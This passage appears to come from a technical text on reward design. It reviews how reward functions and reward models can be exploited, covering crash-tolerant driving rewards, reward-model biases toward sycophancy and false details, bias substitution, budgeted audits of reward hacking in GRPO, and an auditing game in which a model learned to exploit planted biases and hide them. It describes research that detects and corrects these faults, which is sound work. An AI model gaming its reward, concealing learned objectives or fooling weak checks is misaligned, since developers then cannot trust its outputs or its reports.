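Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone with a stake in the car would rather leave it parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the car that crashed scored higher in seven of them. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table lists four of the nine.

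| Reward designed for | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CARLA driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 points for a total wreck, so a car that crashes after 500 metres keeps almost all of its 500 points. The motion planner's reward subtracts points whenever the car is slower than its target speed, so standing still for six minutes loses far more points than crashing. Only the intersection reward ranks the three outcomes correctly.

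These returns are estimates because Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several of the rewards. They expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. They also left out discounting, which they treat as an aid to learning rather than part of the task.

Before any training, two comparisons would reveal the problem with a fixed bonus for reading in the tutoring system's reward. The 60/40 split has to score higher than all maths, which requires a bonus above 1 point, and higher than all reading, which requires a bonus below 1 point. A designer who saw this contradiction would know to change the form of the reward instead of its numbers.

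A reward can pass one comparison and fail another, so it matters which outcomes are compared. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the route that a car covers. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, and another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average half the maximum reward, but Knox and colleagues would rather commute with the service that cancels.

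### Calculating how much risk a reward accepts

Ranking a crash below a parked car is a low standard, because it leaves open how many safe trips make up for one crash. The indifference-point check measures this. It uses three runs: a crash (A), staying parked (B) and a safe arrival (C). The designer finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

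G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A).

Rearranging the formula gives the number of safe trips for each crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(B)).

Knox and colleagues then convert this number into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

The 0.5 is the half trip the car completes before it crashes. The reward favours driving if the car travels further than this distance between crashes, and staying parked if it crashes more often.

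Suppose every trip is 10 km long, and the designers give 10 points for arriving, 5 points for covering half the route, and −50 for a crash. A safe arrival scores 10, a parked car scores 0, and a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. Driving and parking score the same on average when there are 45/10 = 4.5 safe trips for each crash, which makes p, the probability of a safe arrival, about 0.82. The car then covers (4.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 50 km per crash, so driving scores higher than parking if crashes are any rarer than one every 50 km.

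This reward gives 1 point per kilometre, so 50 km of driving offsets the 50-point penalty for a crash. A designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points. The 50-point penalty is too small by a factor of 20,000, though it may look severe beside the 10 points for arriving.

The same arithmetic works for the two published rewards that score a crash lower than parking. In the intersection reward, a safe crossing scores 1.8 points more than waiting and a crash scores 9.1 points less, so about five safe crossings offset one crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashes every 0.11 km scores the same as one that waits. For the other reward, which is for driving through crowds, the break-even rate is one crash every 1.02 km.

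Knox and colleagues compared these distances with estimates for human drivers in the United States. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest, at 1.02 km, would favour a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The human estimate is rough because it multiplies sober drivers' crash risk by 37 to allow for alcohol, but the gap is so large that the comparison would hold even if the estimate were well off.

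Human crash rates only loosely bound how much risk a reward should allow. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing a more exact figure by expressing every attribute in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If each kilometre of travel were worth $1 to everyone affected, and deaths were the only cost, driving would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. People could then debate the dollar values, which have meaning outside the training code.

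The check doesn't work for people who give avoiding crashes strict priority, since they have no indifference point.

### Whether heavy penalties stop learning

A car that has only begun to learn would lose points on almost every trip if the penalty for a crash were a million points. It could correctly learn that it isn't fit to drive, stay parked, and never get the practice it needs. This is an argument for keeping crash penalties low.

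Knox and colleagues reply that designers can instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or add shaping openly and carefully. They also note that a penalty's effect depends on how well the car currently drives. In the example with 10 km trips, a car that crashes every 100 km still earns more reward than it loses under a penalty of 50. Once the car crashes only every 10,000 km, the same penalty removes 0.5% of what it earns, so the car gains little by becoming safer.

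Knox and colleagues therefore propose that designers write down the penalty they want, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to its full value as the driving improves, so that the car ends up training on the true reward. They didn't test this, and they leave it to later work to show that systems can learn well from rewards that pass the checks. Designers would also have to choose how fast to raise the penalty, which may take trial and error. Knox and colleagues consider that acceptable for shaping, because it leaves the task itself unchanged.

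### Changing one attribute of a response

Knox and colleagues suggest that their checks could partly test learned rewards too, although a reward model has no explicit crash penalty to inspect. To check a suspected loophole, they recommend calculating the return of the bad run, then changing the run as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and calculating the return again. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Researchers now do the same with text by rewriting a response to add one attribute, keeping everything else as similar as they can, and comparing the scores.

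Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five attributes this way: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the attribute, and then rewrote that version to have less. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better.

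They calculated two rates for each attribute. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the attribute. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority's.

A high skew rate isn't always a fault, because people may share the preference. The four reward models in the test picked the more structured response 89.5% of the time, but people picked it about as often, and the miscalibration rate was only about 15%. The models differed from people much more on length and jargon. They picked the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people.

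A reward model can also favor a kind of response as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual pairs. The reward models picked sycophantic responses about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority in roughly 40% of pairs.

Across the five attributes, miscalibration averaged 39.4%. Some of this reflects disagreement among the judges. Excluding ties and split votes, the published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs. A model that differs from the majority is therefore more clearly wrong about vagueness than about length.

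The rewrites are also imperfect. In one of the paper's examples, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise also specifies at least 30 minutes a day. A model that scored this answer higher might be rewarding the added information rather than the length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested the chat models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models picked the sycophantic response in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about 50%. This matters for training because developers also use AI judges to supply rewards.

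The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from human choices made for other reasons. In 2,500 comparisons from their training data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the controlled pairs, people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the attributes stand out more in the controlled pairs, while in ordinary data they are mixed with other features. For example, people may have been choosing expert answers that happened to contain jargon.

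To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute, added the attribute to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the other one. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Attribute | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
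| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Before retraining, the models picked structured responses about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones slightly less often, so training them against those attributes probably overcorrected. Developers need to know how often people pick responses with an attribute, as well as how often the model does, before they decide to retrain. The models' average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

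### Searching for biases that nobody listed

A test of five attributes can't detect biases involving other attributes. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose the attributes as well. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, on 20 topics such as medical advice, Python errors and conspiracy theories.

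For each topic, several open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the scored answers and suggests attributes that the higher-scoring ones tend to have. A rewriting model then adds each attribute to existing answers. The search records the average change in reward and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judges, prefers the version with the attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if it raises the reward but Claude prefers the version with it less than half the time. The search keeps the attributes closest to the Pareto front of these two measures, uses a language model to generate variations on them, and repeats the process.

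The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. On new prompts, ten of them significantly raised the reward, and Claude was significantly less likely to prefer them. The strangest was putting three spaces between words, which the search reached from a single sampled answer with a typo.

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Claude prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
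| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

More seriously, when users asked about events that never happened, the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official without citing a source. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader attribute by adding specific false details about the event. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although Claude preferred the version with false details in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 predicts that 93% of people would prefer the false details. When users asked for help with unethical behaviour, the model also favoured answers describing the mistakes that get people caught.

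Other confirmed items are less clearly faults, such as giving steps for reporting unethical behaviour, or suggesting that someone distressed by a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional. Wang and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and kept only those that seemed undesirable, but unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, they didn't collect judgements from a panel of people.

The effect of an attribute can also depend on the topic. Turning text into a list changed the reward by only 0.02 on average across a broad mix of prompts, but added 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A test on general prompts alone would have suggested that lists barely affected the reward.

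To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, with separate versions that added or subtracted points for section headings, lists, or openings such as "Sure". They then tested whether the language model that proposes attributes in the first step of the search would identify the planted one. It could, even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the planted bias. It succeeded most often when the attribute appeared in some of the sampled answers but not in nearly all of them. The success rates are uncertain because each is based on only ten attempts. Eight successes in ten, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 94%.

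The difficulty with rare attributes matters because reinforcement learning can make a model produce responses it almost never gave before. Repeated search may help, since it reached triple spaces through several variations. When Wang and colleagues kept the total at 320 candidates, five rounds of variation found more and stronger biases than one large batch, but they ran each version only once.

A bias that the search finds may never affect training, because a language model may never write with triple spaces, for example. An audit that finds nothing doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a reward model can provably do well on a fixed set of responses and still lead training to a bad policy. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model itself to search adversarially for such blind spots, also without a preset list of attributes.

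### Explaining individual scores

Wang and colleagues tested only one family of reward models because Claude's judgements were expensive. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small language model that can explain a reward model's choice between any two responses in one step.

Two edits test each explanation. If the explanation is that the reward model favours more definite wording, adding such wording to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. During training, the explainer learns to prefer explanations that pass both tests over those that fail one or both. The table shows how often explanations from a 4-billion-parameter explainer passed both tests on 300 new pairs of responses.

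| Reward model | GPT-4o's explanations | RewardExplainer's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 42.9% |

More than half of the trained explainer's explanations still failed at least one test. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the other, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests by chance. A developer should therefore treat each explanation as a guess and test it with both edits before acting on it.

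He et al. used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B to list six possible biases in the model. It seemed to give higher scores to answers with padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details, mentions of related topics, more definite wording, and precise statements of confidence. In their example, the plain answer is that the user can expect around 70% accuracy. One altered version changes "can" to "should", and another adds that the estimate has 80–90% confidence. Neither change adds evidence, but both may make the answer seem more credible.

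He and colleagues gave the explainer no fixed list of attributes, but its training data included Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs and another collection of known reward hacks. A report from the explainer that a reward model favours padding is therefore not an independent discovery.

He and colleagues also used the six biases to retrain the reward models, again by adding a bias to the rejected response. The Mistral model's score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the explanations. The Skywork model's score rose only from 76.9 to 78.0, and ordinary data raised it to 77.6. Both models scored slightly lower than before on JudgeBench, a test of general ability.

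### How many words make up for a mistake

The distance per collision is an exchange rate that shows how much progress makes up for a crash. The tests of reward models don't give such a rate between attributes, such as how large a loss of accuracy 100 extra words can make up for. Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often an attribute raises the score, Wang and colleagues measure by how much, and He and colleagues check that the score moves in the expected direction.

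The Skywork results come closest because they put several attributes on the same scale. On how-to prompts, a list added 2.30 to the reward, about twice as much as bold text, which added 1.04. But both are matters of presentation, and the figure for false details comes from a different set of prompts.

The scores from the school maths test by Fein and colleagues could be used to calculate a more useful rate. The difference in score between a wrong answer and the short correct one measures the value of being correct, and the difference between the short and wordy correct answers measures the value of the extra words. If being correct added 2 points and 300 extra words added 1 point, 600 words of padding would make up for a wrong answer. Fein and colleagues used these answers to test for length bias and did not calculate a rate.

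A single exchange rate between objectives might not describe a reward model well, because the model's rate, unlike that of a hand-written weighted sum, can change with the topic and the length of the answer. The first 100 extra words might raise the score and the next 100 lower it. Developers would have to measure the rate at several lengths and for several kinds of mistake, and then ask people whether they would accept the same trades.

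The indifference-point formula could help with this. Reward model scores have no natural zero or unit, but the formula depends only on ratios of score differences, so neither matters. Suppose a cautious answer to a medical question scores 3, while a confident answer scores 4 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The two have the same expected score when

3 = 4p + 1(1 − p),

which gives p = 2/3. Apart from the KL penalty, training would favour the confident answer whenever it was right more than two thirds of the time. A doctor can judge whether an error rate of one in three is acceptable, but can't judge whether a score of 3 is.

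This calculation assumes that the reward model gives a confident answer a lower score when the answer is wrong. If it gives a score of 4 whether the answer is right or wrong, training favours confidence at any error rate. The Skywork model's higher scores for false details about made-up events suggest that reward models can make this mistake.

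## Measuring the trained model

Checks on fixed responses, including edited pairs that differ in one attribute, show how a reward scores existing text, but training then changes what the model writes. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper by Max Lamparth and colleagues, distinguishes the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, which is what a model produces after training on the reward. If the starting model gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 times, a test set of 1,000 of its answers has only about a 10% chance of containing one, but training can still make that kind of answer common.

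### How removing one bias can increase another

Developers who find a bias in a reward model usually try to remove it, often by estimating how strongly the score depends on the unwanted feature across the audit responses and subtracting that amount. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's accuracy, its length and how confident it sounds, and people care only about accuracy. Subtracting length removes the score's dependence on length but leaves its dependence on confidence unchanged. The corrected score will always pass a test for length bias on the same responses, because the developers calculated the correction from them.

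Removing the reward for length can still change how confident the trained model sounds, because length and confidence are correlated. Hedges such as "I may be wrong, but" add words, so a model's shorter answers may tend to sound more confident. The reward for length therefore partly offsets the reward for sounding confident, and removing it strengthens the push towards confident answers. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

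Response length was also linked to sycophancy in a study of 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by users whom other users had judged to be at fault. After controlling for the model and the post, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so training a model to be brief could also make it more sycophantic.

To classify a correction, they compare a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward.

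| Change in true reward | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| No change | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can mean that the developers subtracted too much, or that the feature carried useful information, as when a longer answer explains more.

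### Why a fixed test can't tell these outcomes apart

Theorem 3.9 of the paper concerns four of these outcomes: success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. For any strength β of the KL penalty, there are four starting models that each lead to a different one of these outcomes, even though the reward, the correction and the audit data are identical. Any score that developers compute from the audit data is therefore the same in all four cases, even if they know the true reward of every audit response.

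In the proof, each response has three numbers, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. The original reward adds all three, and the corrected reward leaves out length. The numbers are normally distributed in every starting model, but their correlations differ between models. Under the formula for the best KL-regularised policy, rewarding length also raises any attribute that is positively correlated with length in the starting model. Removing that reward changes confidence and accuracy each by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. The table uses β = 1 and gives changes in standard deviations.

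| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5 for confidence, so the second bias falls along with the first. The paper's definition counts both rises and falls in another unwanted feature, which is a weakness because most developers would welcome a fall in a second bias. If the sign of the correlation is reversed, the second bias rises instead and the proof still works.

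The result is less surprising given that the outcome of training depends on the starting model, and the audit data in the proof contain no information about that model. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge an exception. If the audit responses come from the starting model and developers know β, they can weight each response by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained model will do. But this estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely gives.

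Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings intact but has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β. A correction can therefore change how far training moves the model without changing the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark.

Audit scores are still informative. The paper cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained policies on ten reward models. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.61. The correlation was 0.75 when they used the reward model to pick the best of several responses instead of training a policy.

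A companion theorem shows that measuring the true reward and every unwanted feature in both trained models is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is hard to apply in practice because developers need a trustworthy measure of the true reward and a complete list of unwanted features.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found a preference for false details. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and ran each setting with four random seeds.

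| Measure | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while TriviaQA consists of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. The stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is right. With the largest penalty, the model was wrong more often on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

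With the penalty, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points and confidence rose by 4, so most of the widening gap between them came from lost accuracy. Training without the penalty left both about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. The mechanism is less certain, because the researchers didn't test whether the reward for sounding confident caused it or whether the penalised models refused more questions.

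The size of the loss is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at the largest penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the smaller penalty had no clear effect. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy did not change significantly, although one might have expected it to because of the link with length.

### When a bias disappears only on average

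Another experiment tested a published correction that fits a curve for reward as a function of answer length, then subtracts that curve from the reward. Across five reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. These figures pool answers to many prompts, but training methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

An invented example shows why that matters. Two answers to an easy question have 100 and 200 words and score 2 and 1. Two answers to a hard question have 300 and 400 words and score 2.5 and 1.5. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero. Yet for each question the shorter answer scores one point more, so training would favour short answers.

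Similarly, after the correction in the experiment, four of the five reward models scored shorter answers to the same prompt higher than longer ones, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. On general instructions, the correction made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. On school maths problems, it lowered accuracy for one reward model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

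A different correction, designed by Fein and colleagues to compare answers to the same prompt, improved results on general instructions for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so a test by an outside group would be useful.

### What thirty studies didn't measure

Lamparth and colleagues looked for evidence of success in 30 published works on correcting reward biases. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment. Twelve others found that the trained model improved, but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the correction's effect on the trained model's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model sounded.

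A reader can't tell from these works whether removing one bias made another worse. This doesn't show that the corrections failed. The standard is strict, and most of the works came out before anyone had proposed it.

The recommended protocol starts by training one model on the original reward and another on the corrected reward, or by using each reward to pick the best of several responses. Developers then compare the quality of the two sets of responses, using a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and compare at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. They repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family and report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores. If quality falls, they try subtracting only part of the bias. If quality improves at some partial strength, the full correction was too large.

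The paper treats a change as real when it exceeds about two standard errors. If developers track ten independent features, the probability that at least one exceeds this threshold by chance is 40%. The paper uses this threshold despite the false alarms because a stricter one would miss more substitutions. Averages can also hide a change, for example when a model becomes overconfident on some questions and too hesitant on others.

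### Plotting each attribute separately

The same reasoning applies to any reward that combines several attributes. A rising total can hide a falling attribute, as in multi-reward hacking, where the model optimizes the easier reward at the expense of the others. For example, if a reward adds the share of answers that are correct to the share that are short, the total rises when the model gives many more short answers and slightly fewer correct ones.

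| Training step | Correct | Short | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 58% | 50% | 1.08 |
| 200 | 52% | 80% | 1.32 |
| 300 | 40% | 95% | 1.35 |

The total reward rises at every step while correctness falls. Separate curves also show how much correctness the model loses as it gains brevity. In the first 100 steps, it loses 2 points of correctness and gains 30 of brevity. In the last 100, it loses 12 and gains 15. A developer who would accept the first tradeoff but not the last could stop training at step 100.

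The length-penalty experiment provides an example of such a rate. Going from no penalty to the smaller one removed 16 tokens and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points, or 0.25 points per token. Going from the smaller penalty to the larger one removed 18 tokens and lowered accuracy by 11 points, or 0.61 points per token. The uncertainty in both steps is large, but people can use these figures to judge the trade-off.

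For each important attribute, developers also need at least one measure that doesn't come from the reward, in case a reward channel is faulty.

### How many outputs it takes to measure a share

The school can check its proportion constraint only by counting over many sessions, and the count has a sampling error. If the true share is p and the school checks n independent sessions, the 95% margin of error is about

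1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

To know a share of 40% to within 5 percentage points, the school therefore needs

n = 1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05² ≈ 369 sessions.

| Margin of error | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 92 |
| 5 points | 369 |
| 2 points | 2,305 |
| 1 point | 9,220 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many sessions.

Enforcing a minimum can take more data than estimating a share. Suppose the school checks 370 sessions and raises an alarm only if a share as low as the one it finds would occur less than 5% of the time if the true share were 40%. The alarm then sounds when reading makes up less than about 35.8% of the sample. If the true share has dropped to 35%, the school will notice only 63% of the time. To notice 80% of the time, it needs about 580 sessions.

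The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent. Under a fixed bonus for reading, each pupil may get the same subject in every session, as with the ten pupils whose advantage in maths varied. In that case, the school learns no more from ten sessions with each of 37 pupils than from one session with each, and the margin of error is about 16 points instead of 5. The same problem arises with language models when many of the sampled responses answer the same few prompts.

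An overall share can also hide large differences between groups. If 300 pupils spend half their sessions on reading and 100 pupils spend a tenth, the overall share is 40%. To find such differences, the school has to calculate the share for each group, and each group with a share near 40% needs about 370 sessions of its own for a 5-point margin. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 groups all meet the target exactly, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes it. A second sample from the groups that appear to miss the target can help show whether they really do.

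A rare fault can be absent from 300 independent responses and still have a true rate as high as 1%. Measuring each personality separately would have helped with ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, since most came from one of them.

### Where to spend a limited number of strong checks

Counting is easy when software can label each output. Often the reliable check, such as a full test suite or an expert's review, takes too much time or money to use on every output, so training relies on a weaker check that the model can fool. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of strong checks during GRPO training. It defines a hack as a response that passes the weak check but would fail the strong one.

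Under GRPO, a hack's advantage depends on how many other responses in its group pass. If k of K responses pass the weak check and all the others get the same failing reward, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

In a group of 16 responses, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only response that passes, 1.68 if four pass, and 0.56 if 12 pass. A strong check therefore prevents the most harm in groups where few responses pass. The paper's method, low-pass budgeted audits, checks every passing response in the group with the fewest passes, then moves to the group with the next fewest, and continues until the budget runs out.

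The reward for a caught hack also matters. In one of the test environments, a pass earns 3.5 points and a failure 0.5. In a group of four hacks and 12 failures, giving the caught hacks 0.5 makes all 16 rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the caught hacks get −2.5, they score 3 points below a failure instead of 3 points above it. Every advantage changes sign, and training discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them if they had gone uncaught.

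Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model that was already hacking in 24% of its responses. The budget covered a third of the responses that passed the weak check, and every method used the same penalty.

| Which passes get a strong check | Share of hacks in the last ten of 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | near zero |
| Groups in random order | 36% to 52% |
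| Individual responses at random | 46% to 56% |

The ranges cover three seeds. The successful method also used about half as many strong checks, because its budget shrank as hacking declined. Both the order and the penalty were necessary. When caught hacks received only the reward for a failure, starting with the low-pass groups was no better than choosing groups at random.

In a second environment, with arithmetic puzzles and a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared this method with random checks that use larger corrections, which are meant to have the same average effect as checking every response. One version gave a caught hack −5.94 points, where a full check would have given −0.8. Two versions also reduced hacking, but their final accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower. The researchers attribute this loss to the randomness of the updates. Checking every pass gave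 about the same accuracy as the low-pass method, which used 28% as many strong checks.

The method misses hacking when it is universal, because a group of 16 hacks gets equal rewards before and after the check. It also assumes that the strong check is reliable and that the model doesn't learn to fool it.

Developers can't use these checks to estimate how often the model hacks, because groups with few passes aren't a random sample. Li and colleagues ran the strong check on every response to calculate the rates in the table. A team that can't run it on every response should set aside some checks for a random sample.

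### Recovering learned biases from the model

These measurements all require someone to know what to look for. Another approach is to examine the trained model for signs of what it learned to exploit. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this approach with an auditing game. They trained a model on 52 invented claims about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The model learned to act on these supposed preferences, and further training taught it to hide them. Teams of researchers then tried to find out what was wrong with the model, but not all of them succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

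In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for such biases by comparing a model with the version from before its extra training. They run both versions on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they find the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the earlier version to the later one, then identify the tokens that appear on these lists most often. They recommend using about 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each.

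On an open copy of the game's model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, the method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. These included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. The tokens it found depended on the text used. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method found colour words, which match a planted bias about answers in Spanish.

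A token can hint at a bias but doesn't identify it. "Kotlin" suggests a topic, but a reader can't tell from the token that the planted bias is that reward models penalise a particular feature of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to biases because they had the list of planted biases. The most prominent tokens were forms of "AI", the general subject of all 52 claims, so the method partly detects what the training texts were about. A bias towards long or confident answers may have no characteristic word.

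In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) get the model to report on itself. They train a small set of additional weights that stay off while the model answers. They then switch the weights on, and the model reviews its answer and marks it pass or fail. The training examples contained none of the 52 biases.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
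| The game's model, without the added weights | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The game's model, with the added weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The reviews often named the planted bias as well. A version that had seen no training examples about reward hacking or sycophancy did equally well overall. However, the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four ways of asking for the review.

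Half the answers in this test exploited a bias, far more than most developers would expect in ordinary use. If only 1% did, a reviewer with the same error rates would flag about 5.6% of answers, and only about one flag in six would be correct. The share of flagged answers would therefore greatly overstate how many exploit a bias, though developers could still use the flags to decide which answers to check by hand.

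Both methods had an advantage that ordinary audits may lack, because the model had learned the planted biases as explicit claims that it could reveal. A model that becomes overconfident under a length penalty may never have encountered a description of the bias it exploits. Dietz and colleagues included overconfidence among their training topics, but their test on the game's model doesn't show whether a review would catch a bias that came only from the reward.

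## Training with constraints and priorities instead of one sum

If the school finds that reading has fallen below 40% of sessions, it can raise the reading bonus by hand. An adaptive multiplier makes the same correction automatically during training, raising the bonus when there is too little reading and lowering it when there is more than enough. These adjustments can hold the tutoring system at 60/40 on average, which no fixed bonus can do.

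### A bonus that follows the shortfall

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a general rule for updating the multiplier. For the tutoring system, with one update a week, it becomes

new bonus = old bonus + η × (0.4 − this week's reading share),

where η is the step size and the bonus never goes below zero. With η = 0.5, a week of nothing but maths raises the bonus by 0.2, and a week of nothing but reading lowers it by 0.3. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.95 and the system always follows the best policy for the current bonus.

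| Week | Bonus | Best policy | Change in bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | All maths | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.15 | All reading | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | All maths | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | All reading | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | All maths | +0.20 |

In week 6 the bonus is back at 0.95 and the cycle repeats. Over the five weeks, 40% of sessions are reading and the average gain is 2.6 points, the best result the school permits. But in any one week the policy teaches only maths or only reading. If training stopped after week 5, the school would get a system that teaches only maths.

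Training usually changes a policy gradually, but the policy still swings. The bonus keeps rising as long as reading is below 40%, so when reading reaches 40%, the bonus is already above 1 and pushes reading higher. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy this way in the patrol problem with a base and two regions. After the multiplier for one region passed the point where the best policy changes, the learned policy took about 8,000 more rounds of training to switch.

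### What has to be deployed

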